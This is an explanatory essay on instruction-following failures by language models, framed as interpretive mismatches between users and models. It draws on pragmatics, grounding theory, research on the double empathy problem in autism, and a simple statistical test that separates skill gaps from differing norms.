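# Instruction-following failures as two-sided mismatches between users and language models

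## What it means for a model to misunderstand an instruction

An instruction-following failure occurs when a language model's output is not what the user wanted from the instruction. For example, someone asks a chat assistant to tidy the prose of a report and gets back a report with a different argument, or asks a coding tool to fix one bug and finds that it has rewritten three files. Some of these failures may occur because the user and the model interpret the same words by different norms, rather than because the model fell short, which is the usual explanation. Two people from different places can misunderstand each other in a similar way even when both speak good English.

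A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing by having it predict each next word or piece of a word and adjusting its internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. After this stage, the model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Given the line "Write a poem about rain", it may continue with more homework assignments, because that is what comes next on some web pages. Developers therefore train it again on examples of instructions with suitable answers. People then compare or score several answers to the same instruction, and further training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely.

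Human ratings of model answers contain judgements about what an instruction calls for. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of such ratings, raters judge an answer's length against the length expected for the prompt, so two answers of the same length can get different marks under different prompts. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" counts as succinct, while an answer that repeats the question and adds reasons counts as verbose. A model trained on such ratings learns, among other things, one group of people's sense of how long an answer should be.

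### One request, several readings

"Make this shorter" is a common request to language models. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) used logs of real ChatGPT conversations to test whether a program can guess the next change a user will ask for. Guessing "Make it shorter and more concise" every time matched about 6% of the actual requests. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that editing in general made up almost a quarter of use in a sample of prompts to Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat.

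Suppose a project manager pastes in a 600-word memo, with sections on progress, budget, staffing and risks, and types "make this shorter". One editor might cut the filler and return 540 words with every point intact. Others might rewrite each sentence to halve the memo's length, drop only the staffing section, or reduce the memo to four lines. All of these versions comply with the request as worded, but the manager will be happy with perhaps one or two. If the conversation has run for a while, "this" could mean the whole memo or only its last paragraph. Neither a person nor a model could tell from the words alone which version she wants.

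*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification. Ambiguity is a property of language itself, where an expression has more than one meaning. A request is underspecified when the request and its context together do not single out the action the user intended. "Shorter" is hardly ambiguous, since everyone knows what it means, but it leaves open how much shorter and what may be sacrificed. If the manager had mentioned earlier that the memo must fit on one page, the same request would have been much less underspecified.

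Researchers use the word "underspecified" in different ways. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses it only for requests that pose a clear problem but leave out facts needed to solve it, and counts doubt about which problem the user means as ambiguity. The broader sense is more useful for instructions to models, where an instruction is underspecified if it leaves open something the result depends on. Researchers also write underspecified instructions. *AmbigNLG* (2024) points to a summarisation task in a research benchmark whose instruction was simply "Your task is to summarize them", which doesn't specify length, style or which points to keep.

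On average, a model's answers vary more when an instruction leaves something open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that coding models' programs disagreed with one another 2.79 times as much on underspecified exercises as on the originals. But on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, ten programs for the same task all behaved identically. A user who reran one of these requests to see whether the answer changed would have seen no sign that the instruction had other readings.

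### How people fill in what the words leave out

Between people, gaps like these mostly pass unnoticed, because the hearer closes them by inference. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how, in lectures at Harvard in 1967. His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation make the contribution that its shared purpose requires at that point, and expect the same of each other. Under it he placed four groups of maxims:

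- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief.

The maxims matter here more as premises for hearers than as advice to speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* retells an example in which a driver mentions being low on petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a station round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the station is open, but the reply would be irrelevant if it were shut, so the driver concludes that it is open. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature. The speaker can cancel it, in this case by adding "but I don't know whether it's open". The same kind of inference explains why people normally respond to "Could you close the door?" by closing the door rather than answering "yes".

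An editor with the manager's memo can reason in this way and still go wrong. The editor could argue from Quantity that a writer who wanted a whole section gone would have named it, so the edit should keep all the content and trim the wording. The editor could also argue from Relation that a writer who has just complained that the director reads nothing over a page has no use for a 540-word version, so the edit should cut something substantial. Each argument is sound given what it assumes the purpose to be. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) reviews nine fields of research on misunderstanding and finds that a common source of trouble is that speaker and hearer rely on the same conversational expectations but start from different background assumptions.

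Common ground keeps those assumptions in line. It consists of what two speakers both know, and know that they both know, and so can leave unsaid. The manager's deputy has shortened a dozen of these memos and knows that the director never reads the staffing section. The deputy also knows that the manager knows this, so three words are enough. A model given only the memo and the request has none of that history.

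People also build common ground as they talk, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. In one recorded exchange, a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. She repeats "have a car?", he confirms, and only then does she answer no. Alan had spoken the whole question before she checked, but on Clark and Brennan's analysis he had not yet succeeded in asking it. A contribution has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting next turn, or unbroken attention. The two aim for a shared belief that the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

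They add that speakers try to minimize the total effort of both parties. It often takes less effort to say something rough and let the other person help finish it than to polish the sentence first. "Make this shorter" is rough in this way, and a colleague would help finish it with a puzzled look or by asking "how much?" When a model immediately returns a rewritten memo, the manager has no evidence of how it understood the request until she sees the finished work. She can still object, which would also be grounding, but only if she notices what was cut. She may also be less inclined to object to a model. Abbaschian describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people started repairs less often when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words they were answering, though the agents of that time were far weaker than current models.

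Inference from maxims and inference from common ground both depend on interpretive norms, which differ between groups. An interpretive norm is a habit or rule people use to infer a speaker's meaning from their words, such as how literally to take a request or whether "shorter" permits deleting content. Speakers of different languages often encounter such differences. For example, "Have you eaten?" is a routine greeting in Chinese, but English speakers may hear it as prying. The linguist Jenny Thomas (1983) called such cases pragmatic failure, and Abbaschian stresses her point that it can happen even when both sides are competent in the language they are using.

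### Three kinds of failure

A bad output is not yet a misunderstanding. Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a material difference between the meaning a speaker sought to convey, M, and the meaning the listener reconstructed, M′:

d(M, M′) ≥ τ

Here d measures how far apart the two meanings are, and τ is the point at which the difference would change the listener's action, commitment or conclusion. Whether the manager had 300 or 310 words in mind falls below this threshold, but whether she wanted to keep the budget section is well above it. The formula measures the gap between two people, not which of them caused it.

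Many instruction-following failures involve no such gap, and some of these are failures of ability. If the manager asks for exactly 250 words with every figure kept, and the model tries to do this but miscounts and returns 263, it interpreted the request as she meant it but could not carry it out.

Others are broken requirements. The model could have kept every figure and was plainly asked to, but two are missing. She and colleagues give a starker case, in which a user tells an agent (a model that can operate other software) to request $30 from Daniel and the agent proposes to send Daniel $30. Such failures are common when there are many requirements. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 358 programming tasks with explicit conditions, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8 (since overtaken by newer models), met 70.1% of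 the individual requirements but met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks. Across the agents, compliance was lowest for conditions on output format and reporting, at 41.0%. Inability is a poor explanation for much of that, because an agent that can repair a program can presumably also list the commands it ran.

The remaining failures are divergent readings, in which the model acts on a meaning that the words of the request allow but the user didn't intend. The memo without its staffing section is one example. In another of She and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets, when the user might equally have wanted to reject the request or just hear about it.

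The mismatch account can apply only to failures in which the model interprets an instruction differently from how the user meant it. Better grounding might have prevented such a failure, but more shared background would not help a model that cannot count or that ignores a clear order.

Sorting real failures into these groups is harder than defining the groups. Zhu and colleagues had a language model label the causes of 20,726 failures using the text of each requirement and the grader's reasoning. The model attributed 38.2% to the agent not perceiving the requirement, 21.9% to the agent giving it low priority, 14.5% to partial compliance, 6.9% to interference from the software that connects the model to its tools, and 5.2% to limited capability, which leaves about 13% for misunderstanding. These labels are guesses, and they come from a test that spells out its requirements. The share of misunderstandings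 could be quite different in everyday chat, where "make this shorter" may be the entire instruction.

A model's output alone can mislead readers about whether it misunderstood an instruction. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) warns that people often diagnose faulty reasoning when the model misread an unclear prompt and reasoned sensibly from that reading. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instructions to be brief shortened large models' answers by 60% but small models' answers by only 15%. When the prompt allowed one sentence of explanation, a longer reply broke a clear requirement. When it set no limit, the small models may have been unable to compress their answers, or they may have had a looser standard of "brief", and the word counts are consistent with either explanation.

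### Two accounts of a divergent reading

The deficit account attributes a misunderstanding to one party's lack of ability. When that party is a language model, the account holds that the request was good enough for any competent reader and that the model lacked the skill to infer what the user left unsaid. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) state this view explicitly in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, attributing the limits of AI systems as partners to a "critical deficit", the inability to model common ground. They suggest that this deficit arises because training text captures the conventional meanings of words, while two people in conversation also agree on temporary descriptions that hold only between them. On the deficit account, a model that deletes the staffing section has missed something a good human editor would have grasped, and the remedy is a more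 capable model.

The mismatch account explains a misunderstanding by a difference between two parties' interpretive norms, each of which works among those who share it. It takes only its form from the double empathy problem, Damian Milton's thesis that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and does not claim that models resemble autistic people. On this account, the model in the memo example learned a settled way of interpreting "shorter" from its training examples and raters, while the manager learned a different one from years of working with colleagues. A second model of the same type would have interpreted the request as the first did, and the deputy would have interpreted it as the manager did. The account would also say that the manager was wrong about the model, since she expected it to fill the gap as her deputy would. Retraining the model is therefore only one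 possible remedy. The manager could learn to spell out what she used to leave unsaid, or the two could do more grounding before the model edits the memo.

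## Double empathy between autistic and non-autistic people, and how well it has held up

When Milton published his thesis in 2012, psychologists mostly attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a missing theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a well-known 1985 experiment, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a doll called Sally, who put a marble in her basket and left. Another doll then moved the marble to a box, and the experimenters asked where Sally would look for it. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children pointed to the box, where the marble was, while most of the other children, including those with Down's syndrome, pointed to the basket.

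Baron-Cohen later named the supposed condition "mindblindness". *Challenging Empathic Deficit Models of Autism Through Responses to Serious Literature* describes the long search for empathy deficits that this idea encouraged. Researchers found, for instance, that autistic people were less accurate at inferring emotion from faces and scored lower on several theory of mind tests. But Sheppard and colleagues (2023) point out that, until recently, such research almost always tested how well autistic people interpret non-autistic people, rather than the reverse. Studies like these can't show whether autistic people are poor at reading minds in general or have trouble reading people whose minds are unlike their own.

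Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from a mismatch between the two. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) quotes his description of the problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". He meant that two people who experience the world differently expect different things of a conversation, and the give-and-take between them breaks down. This can happen to any two people, but Milton thought it more likely when one is autistic and the other is not.

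*Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* summarises his explanation for why the blame falls on one side. Non-autistic people seldom have such breakdowns among themselves, or they repair them easily, so when one happens with an autistic person, they conclude that the autistic person caused it.

Milton drew on his own experience, anecdotes and a limited amount of interview material, as Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) note in *Do you feel me?*, so others had to test the idea. If it is right, non-autistic people should misread autistic people too, two autistic people should get on about as well as two non-autistic people, and mixed pairs should do worse than either.

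### Different ideas of what is relevant

Milton's thesis does not explain how two competent people come to misunderstand each other. Williams, Wharton and Jagoe (2021) proposed a mechanism in *Mutual (mis)understanding*, using relevance theory. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed this theory from Grice's work in the 1980s, replacing his maxims with a single expectation that a speaker's words will be worth the effort of interpreting them. An utterance is more relevant the more it adds to what the hearer already has in mind and the less work it takes to interpret. A hearer therefore tries out interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. This works well if the interpretation that comes first to the hearer is the one the speaker expected to come first.

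Williams and her co-authors argue that this condition often fails between autistic and non-autistic people, because different things stand out to them in the same situation. Suppose two colleagues meet in a café and one, who is autistic, says "it's loud in here". The speaker can hear nothing over the coffee grinder and means the remark as a request to leave. The other colleague has barely noticed the grinder, takes the remark as small talk and replies that the place is always popular on Fridays. Both followed the same procedure and reasoned correctly, but they started from different assumptions about what was worth mentioning, and each supposed that the other shared theirs.

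The same paper reports a small study of eight autistic adults, who each discussed loneliness with someone they knew, a non-autistic stranger and an autistic stranger. Conversations between autistic strangers flowed better. But mutual understanding was unexpectedly high in every kind of pairing, so the study shows less of a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people than the theory would suggest.

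There is better evidence that the two groups interpret some conversational signals differently. In non-autistic pairs, mutual gaze and small acknowledgements such as "mm-hm" go with higher rapport. The review *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that in autistic pairs, less use of these signals predicts higher rapport. Clark and Brennan count these signals as evidence of understanding, so a non-autistic speaker may think a quiet autistic listener is lost or bored. Autistic people also often speak in a direct, literal way that other autistic people welcome and non-autistic people sometimes find rude.

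### Passing a story along a chain

The most influential test of the thesis used a diffusion chain, a controlled version of the children's game Telephone. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues brought the method to autism research in their 2020 paper, *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*. A researcher reads a story to the first participant and leaves the room. A second participant comes in, and the first retells the story and leaves. The second then tells a third whatever they remember, and this continues to the eighth person, who tells the story aloud alone.

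The story, about a bear's surreal adventure, contained 30 details, and each person's score was the number they passed on. The researchers made the story hard to predict, so that nobody could fill gaps by guessing, and kept social content out of it. They divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated, starting with a non-autistic person. Participants waited in separate rooms and knew which kind of chain they were in.

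If the trouble comes from a mismatch, autistic chains should do as well as non-autistic ones, and mixed chains should do worst because every retelling crosses from one neurotype to the other. The scores followed this pattern, as people passed on an average of 12.96 details in autistic chains, 12.40 in non-autistic chains and 8.92 in mixed chains across all eight positions. If autistic people were simply worse at communicating, the autistic chains should have lost the most details, with the mixed chains in between.

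Crompton and colleagues also concluded that the mixed chains lost detail faster, and later papers often repeat this. Their own regression doesn't support it. With *n* for a person's position in the chain, the fitted lines are:

non-autistic chains: details = 22.10 − 2.15*n*

mixed chains: details = 16.06 − 1.58*n*

The mixed line starts lower and falls more slowly. The gap narrows from about 5.5 details at the first person to 1.5 at the eighth, perhaps partly because a chain with fewer details has fewer to lose.

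The low start is odd because the first person in each mixed chain was non-autistic and heard the story from the researcher, just like the first person in each non-autistic chain. Two of the three people who began mixed chains passed on only 15 details, while everyone who began another chain passed on at least 18. Those two may just have had worse memories, or, as the researchers suggest, they may have simplified the story for a listener they knew to be autistic. Simplifying it would be a real effect of mixing neurotypes, but it would come from the speaker's beliefs about the listener, not from difficulty being understood.

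To allow for the difference, the researchers rescored each person as a percentage of what the first person in their chain had passed on. The mixed chains still scored lowest, averaging 52% against 59% for non-autistic chains and 64% for autistic chains, so they did lose more after the first person. The gap did not reliably widen as the chain went on.

A larger weakness is that scores within a chain are not independent. If the second person forgets ten details, the next six people cannot recover them. The analysis treated the 72 scores as separate observations, but they came from only nine chains, three of each type, so one forgetful person early in a chain could lower a third of the scores for a condition.

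### The replication

Much of the same team then repeated the study on a far larger scale in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025). The paper was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods and accepted the paper in principle before the results existed. The researchers had predicted that the original finding would hold, and the format left them little room to adjust the analysis when it didn't.

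They tested 311 people, 154 of them autistic, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in 54 chains of up to six people. Each chain passed on two passages of 30 details, a surreal story and a factual text about obscure science. The first person now watched a video of a man reading the passage. Half the mixed chains started with an autistic person, which removed one oddity of the earlier design. The team told about two-thirds of participants which type of chain they were in. This time the main analysis accounted for how scores within a chain depend on one another.

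The mixed chains did no worse than the others on either passage. The researchers measured the strength of this result with Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. For the story, the data were 7.91 times as likely under a model that ignored chain type as under one that included it. For the factual passage, they were 125 times as likely. These Bayes factors are much more informative than a non-significant result alone, which could have meant only that the study was too small or too noisy to detect a difference.

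One result gives some support to the deficit account. On the story, autistic chains lost detail somewhat faster than non-autistic chains (p = 0.042), losing about three more of the 30 details by the sixth person. This result deserves little weight because the effect was small, nobody had predicted it, and the researchers did not report it for the factual passage. The Bayes factor of 7.91 also compares models with and without this kind of interaction, so the same data favour the model without it.

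The rapport ratings partly supported the thesis. Participants rated each conversation on five scales, such as how easy and how awkward it was, for a total between 0 and 500. People retelling a passage in non-autistic chains gave ratings about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Listeners in non-autistic chains gave ratings about 22 points higher than those in mixed chains and 21 points higher than those in autistic chains, though the 21-point gap fell just short of significance. The difference between autistic and mixed chains was negligible, whereas a mismatch account predicts that autistic people would enjoy talking to each other more than talking across neurotypes. The 2020 study had found such a difference only when people rated the person they had listened to.

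Telling people the type of their chain raised rapport a little. Informed listeners rated rapport about 20 points higher than uninformed ones, and the gap for tellers was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people had no clear effect on how much information they passed on.

Crompton and colleagues think the most likely reason for the different outcome is that the new participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, and some had identified themselves as autistic without a clinical diagnosis. These differences also affect how well two people get on, and could have hidden an effect of neurotype. That is plausible, but if the ordinary variety among volunteers is enough to hide the disadvantage of mixing neurotypes, the disadvantage can't be large compared with everything else that makes one retelling better than another.

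They also raise masking as a possible explanation. Masking is the effort many autistic people make to hide autistic behaviour and pass as non-autistic. The autistic participants in the replication were younger than those in the original, averaging about 29 rather than 37, and some research suggests that people mask less as they get older. More masking could have made the mixed conversations go more smoothly, but the study didn't measure masking, so this is a guess.

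Their most useful suggestion concerns the task. A retelling goes mostly one way and is less dynamic than real conversation. It also requires the listener to remember what the speaker says outright, with little need to infer anything else. People could therefore have quite different interpretive norms and still do well at it. This limits both what the replication can rule out and what the 2020 result could have shown, since the task was nearly the same.

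In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested chains that depended less on words. The first participant watched a video of someone folding a Rubik's Twist, a puzzle of 24 connected wedges, into the shape of a dog, then had a minute to practise before showing the next person. The score was the share of wedges in the right place. Performance declined along the chains, but autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains did not differ significantly.

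Wilks and colleagues suggest that their mixed chains may have avoided the trouble seen in 2020 because the task was less verbal. The replication makes that explanation unnecessary, because its mixed chains had no trouble with two wholly verbal passages. The two studies also shouldn't count as independent failures to replicate, because they almost certainly tested the same people. Both had 154 autistic participants with a mean age of 28.68, from the same three universities in the same period.

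### Reading the other group's minds

The claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people has held up better. Sheppard and colleagues (2016) filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to situations such as hearing a joke or receiving a compliment, then showed the clips without sound to non-autistic viewers. The viewers had more trouble identifying the situation when the person was autistic, even though they mostly rated the autistic people as equally expressive. Edey and colleagues (2016) had autistic and non-autistic people animate a pair of triangles to show one coaxing or mocking the other. Non-autistic viewers were better at interpreting animations made by non-autistic people, while autistic viewers did about equally well with both groups' animations.

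Cheang and colleagues tested this with emotions as they unfold. People described events that had made them happy, sad, angry or afraid, and 81 viewers from the general population continuously rated how strong the speaker's emotion was at that moment. The study measured accuracy as the correlation between a viewer's ratings and the speaker's own. Viewers were less accurate for autistic speakers than for non-autistic ones, mainly for happiness (an average of 0.78 against 0.87) and sadness (0.86 against 0.91).

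If the difficulty comes from a mismatch, viewers who are more like the autistic speakers should also do better with them. However, viewers with many autistic traits did no better with these speakers than viewers with few. The clips came from only two autistic and two non-autistic speakers, so the overall difference might partly reflect those four individuals.

Results on whether autistic people read one another well mostly go against the thesis. Brewer and colleagues (2016) found that autistic viewers were as poor as non-autistic viewers at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces. *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026) used a more lifelike test. The researchers secretly filmed pairs of strangers, one autistic and one not, and afterwards asked both what they had been thinking at particular moments. Another 106 adults, 55 of them autistic, watched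 the films and guessed those thoughts. Autistic viewers were less accurate than non-autistic viewers overall, and they had no advantage when the person on screen was autistic.

Of the newer studies, this one gives the most direct evidence for a deficit, but every filmed conversation was between an autistic and a non-autistic person, so the autistic people on screen may have been masking. Viewers also couldn't ask the speaker anything, which rules out grounding.

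The same researchers noticed that in every study that found a clear advantage for same-type pairs, participants were told who was autistic. Viewers in their own study weren't told, and both groups were poor at guessing. The researchers tentatively propose that knowing a partner is autistic creates a sense of belonging, which autistic people experience as better understanding. The effect of disclosure on rapport in the replication fits this idea, but nobody has yet tested it properly.

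Outside observers notice some of the strain in mixed conversations. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students five-minute films of strangers getting to know each other, without saying who was autistic. On average, the students rated mixed conversations as the least smooth and least enjoyable, but only the difference between mixed and non-autistic pairs was statistically significant. The students may therefore have given lower ratings to any conversation that included an autistic person.

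Jones and colleagues also describe earlier work on first impressions, in which non-autistic people quickly judged autistic people unfavourably after seeing or hearing them. The bias disappeared when the non-autistic people only read a transcript of what was said. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from autistic people's manner and appearance rather than from what they say.

### The argument over the theory

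Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue in *The double empathy problem* that the thesis has a "weak derivation chain", a flaw that precedes any experiment. A derivation chain is the series of steps from a theory's concepts, through ways of measuring them, to predictions that data could contradict. If the central concept is vague, every later step is too, and researchers can count almost any awkwardness between two groups as support.

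In an article for The Conversation, the critics say that work on double empathy confuses empathy, which they define as feeling what another person feels, with working out what another person thinks. By that definition, many of the experiments don't measure empathy. The diffusion chains, for example, measure how much of a story survives. The critics also object that the research relies heavily on self-reports and neglects other differences between people, such as gender. They worry that some clinicians already treat the thesis as established and conclude that health professionals can't understand autistic patients.

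Bollen and van Grunsven reply that the critics hold double empathy to a standard that the rival theory also fails. An earlier review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, so vagueness is not limited to Milton's followers. Many standard tests also look for signs of empathy typical of non-autistic people, such as certain facial expressions, and record their absence as a deficit. Bollen and van Grunsven add that calling autistic people deficient in empathy has seriously harmed them, and that their own accounts of easy conversation with one another count as evidence.

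The reply is persuasive about the weakness of the older research, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence for double empathy. It is less convincing on studies in which autistic people struggle to understand each other. Bollen and van Grunsven say that such results need not contradict the thesis, because autistic people grow up surrounded by non-autistic norms and may follow them even with one another. *All the workplace is a stage* similarly attributes misunderstandings between neurodivergent colleagues to the pressure of neurotypical expectations. These explanations may be true, but if success between autistic people supports the thesis and failure doesn't count against it, experiments on autistic pairs can't test it, at least until someone measures masking independently.

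The dispute over the word "empathy" matters less for a comparison with language models than it does in psychology, because the mismatch account depends only on the claim about interpretive norms. Researchers can test that claim without settling what empathy is.

### Which parts have held up

The best-supported part of the thesis is that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Studies using several methods support this, and Bollen and van Grunsven note that even Livingston and her co-authors accept it. Studies also consistently find that many autistic people prefer autistic company and feel more relaxed in it, though most of this evidence comes from people who knew their companions were autistic. Rapport is usually higher between two non-autistic people than in a mixed pair. The evidence that two autistic people have better rapport than a mixed pair is less consistent, and the largest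 experiment did not find this difference.

The claim that information gets lost between autistic and non-autistic people has not held up. It came from a 2020 study with three mixed chains, in which autistic and non-autistic people passed information from one person to the next. A later study with six times as many chains found good evidence against the claim on the same kind of task, though a task that depended more on unstated meaning might still show a loss. The later study did replicate the finding that autistic people pass information to each other about as well as non-autistic people do, which is hard to reconcile with a general deficit in communication.

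## How to tell a mismatch from a deficit, and where the comparison with autism breaks down

A single failed instruction, such as a memo that comes back without its staffing section, fits both the deficit account and the mismatch account. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the partners, as Crompton and colleagues did with chains of autistic people, non-autistic people and a mix of both. Either a person or a model can give the instruction, and either can receive it, which makes four pairings. The two accounts predict different scores for these pairings.

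### What skill alone would produce

Suppose that only skill matters. Each kind of partner has a speaking skill, the chance that it words a request clearly, and a listening skill, the chance that it understands a clear request. An exchange succeeds if both happen, so its chance of success is the speaker's skill times the listener's. Let *a* and *b* stand for human speaking and listening, and *c* and *d* for the model's:

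- human to human: *ab*
- model to model: *cd*
- human to model: *ad*
- model to human: *cb*

The two mixed pairings use the same four skills as the two same-type pairings, so multiplying either two together gives the same result:

*ad* × *cb* = *ab* × *cd*

The square root of such a product is the geometric mean of the two numbers. The ordinary average of two numbers is never below their geometric mean, because (√*x* − √*y*)² can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives (*x* + *y*)/2 ≥ √(*xy*). It follows that:

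(*ad* + *cb*)/2 ≥ √(*ab* × *cd*)

If only skill matters, the average of the mixed pairings can't fall below the geometric mean of the same-type pairings. A geometric mean lies between its two numbers, so the mixed average can't fall below the worse same-type pairing either.

For example, suppose people have a skill of 0.95 at both speaking and listening, and the model has 0.8 at speaking and 0.7 at listening. Two people succeed 90% of the time, two models 56%, a person instructing a model 67%, and a model instructing a person 76%. The two mixed pairings average 71.25%, just above 71.09%, the geometric mean of the person-person and model-model rates. The model's weaker skills lower the success rate of every pairing it takes part in, and two models do worst because both sides are weaker.

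When one kind of partner is better at both speaking and listening, as people are here, each mixed pairing must also score between the two same-type pairings. This holds under any rule for combining skills in which more skill never lowers the score, not only when skills are multiplied.

A fair test has to run the mixed pairing in both directions. Suppose there is no mismatch, and a pair's success rate is the speaker's score multiplied by the listener's. People score 0.5 at speaking and 0.9 at listening, while models score 0.9 at speaking and 0.5 at listening. Both same-type pairings then succeed 45% of the time, but a person instructing a model succeeds only 25% of the time. A model instructing a person succeeds 81% of the time, which raises the mixed average to 53%. In most everyday use of chat assistants, a person gives the instructions, so a study of that direction alone could mistake two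 ordinary weaknesses for a mismatch.

### A phrase with two readings

Now suppose that everyone is equally skilled but a phrase has two readings. "Make this shorter" might mean trimming the wording or dropping whole points. People mean the first reading 90% of the time and take the phrase that way 90% of the time. Models do the same with the second reading. Two partners of the same kind agree if both use their usual reading or both use the other one:

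0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

In a mixed pair, they agree only if one of them departs from habit:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Skill alone can't explain these scores. If scores depended only on skill and both same-type pairings scored 82%, the mixed pairings would average at least 82%.

Most phrases are clearer than this. If 30% of phrases have two readings and everyone understands the rest, same-type pairs succeed 95% of the time and mixed pairs 75%. Skill gaps and different readings can also occur together. The last column below is the product of the two chances, on the assumption that an exchange needs both enough skill and a shared reading.

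| Speaker and listener | Skill gap only | Different readings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Model to model | 56% | 95% | 53% |
| Human to model | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| Model to human | 76% | 75% | 57% |

In the last column, the mixed pairings average 54%, slightly above the score for two models paired together. A researcher who looked only for a mixed average below both same-type scores would miss the mismatch. But the mixed average is well below the geometric mean of the same-type scores, which is 67%.

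Researchers who simulate the evolution of language use similar sums. In Danovski and Brede's model (*On the evolutionary language game in structured and adaptive populations*, 2022), each agent has one table of probabilities for the signal it produces for an object and another for the object it infers from a signal. To score a pair, the model multiplies one agent's production probabilities by the other's matching inference probabilities, adds up the products, and averages the totals for the two directions. Agents start with random languages that communicate poorly, and usually end up sharing one by learning from each other. Two separate populations could presumably each settle on a language that works well among its own members but fails with the other population.

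*Conceptual and empirical problems with game theoretic approaches to language evolution* argues that the probabilities in such models are arbitrary unless they are tied to data. The same is true of the 90% and 30% here. They show what pattern a mismatch would produce in the scores, but only experiments can show whether real scores follow it.

### A mismatch hidden under a deficit

Research on foreign accents has had to separate these two effects. People learning English often report that they understand a fellow learner from their own country better than they understand a native speaker. *The Interlanguage Speech Intelligibility Benefit as Bias Toward Native-Language Phonology* (Wang and van Heuven, 2015) tested for this benefit by having Chinese, Dutch and American listeners identify English vowels spoken by members of all three groups. The raw scores appear to contradict the learners' reports,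 since Chinese listeners identified only 30% of the vowels spoken by Chinese speakers, the lowest score of all nine combinations of speaker and listener groups.

But Chinese speakers were hard for everyone to understand, and Chinese listeners had trouble understanding everyone. Wang and van Heuven therefore calculated what each combination should score if only these general effects mattered. The overall average was 49%. Chinese speakers scored 10 points below average and Chinese listeners 16, so Chinese pairs should have scored about 22%, allowing for rounding. They actually scored 30%, which was 8 points better. Dutch pairs scored 4 points better than expected and American pairs 7.

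Adding the effects can exaggerate the benefit if speakers' and listeners' skills multiply. Multiplying the Chinese speakers' average by the Chinese listeners' average and dividing by the overall average (39 × 33 / 49) gives an expected score of about 26%, which reduces the benefit to 4 points. The same calculation gives a benefit of about 3 points for the Dutch and about 5 for the Americans, so all three groups still show a benefit.

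Wang and van Heuven then combined 130 pairings of speaker and listener groups from three sets of studies. Non-native pairs with the same mother tongue scored 6.8 points above expectation, almost the same as native pairs at 7.0, while non-native pairs with different mother tongues scored 2.4 points below. In raw scores, native pairs were about 30 points ahead of the other combinations, which didn't reliably differ from one another. Learners knew less English, but those with the same mother tongue also shared a way of hearing it. Two models could likewise do badly together and still share norms for interpreting instructions that people don't have.

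### What can go wrong with the test

The skill-only model assumes that each partner's skill is the same for every item. Suppose instead that half the items in a test are easy only for people, who can both describe and recognise them, and the other half are easy only for models. Pairs of people and pairs of models would each score 50%, while mixed pairs would score zero because one partner would lack the skill needed for each item. The averages would look like a mismatch, but the cause would be two separate deficits. Comparing scores item by item would show this, since two models would fail on the items that two people find easy. If people and models instead read the items differently, both same-type pairings would succeed on the items that mixed pairs get wrong.

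Lucky guesses can push the mixed average slightly below the stricter limit. If a listener who has understood nothing still picks the right picture one time in ten, the earlier skill figures give a mixed average of 74.1%, just under the geometric mean of 74.2%. The mixed average still can't fall below the score of the worse same-type pairing.

The model also leaves out adaptation. A user who learns that an assistant cuts too much will start to type "keep every point", and the mixed score will rise even though the assistant still interprets "shorter" the same way. Adaptation can also do harm if it rests on a wrong idea of the partner. This may have happened in the 2020 chains if storytellers simplified the bear story for autistic listeners. A low mixed score could therefore come from what people believe about models rather than from how either side interprets words.

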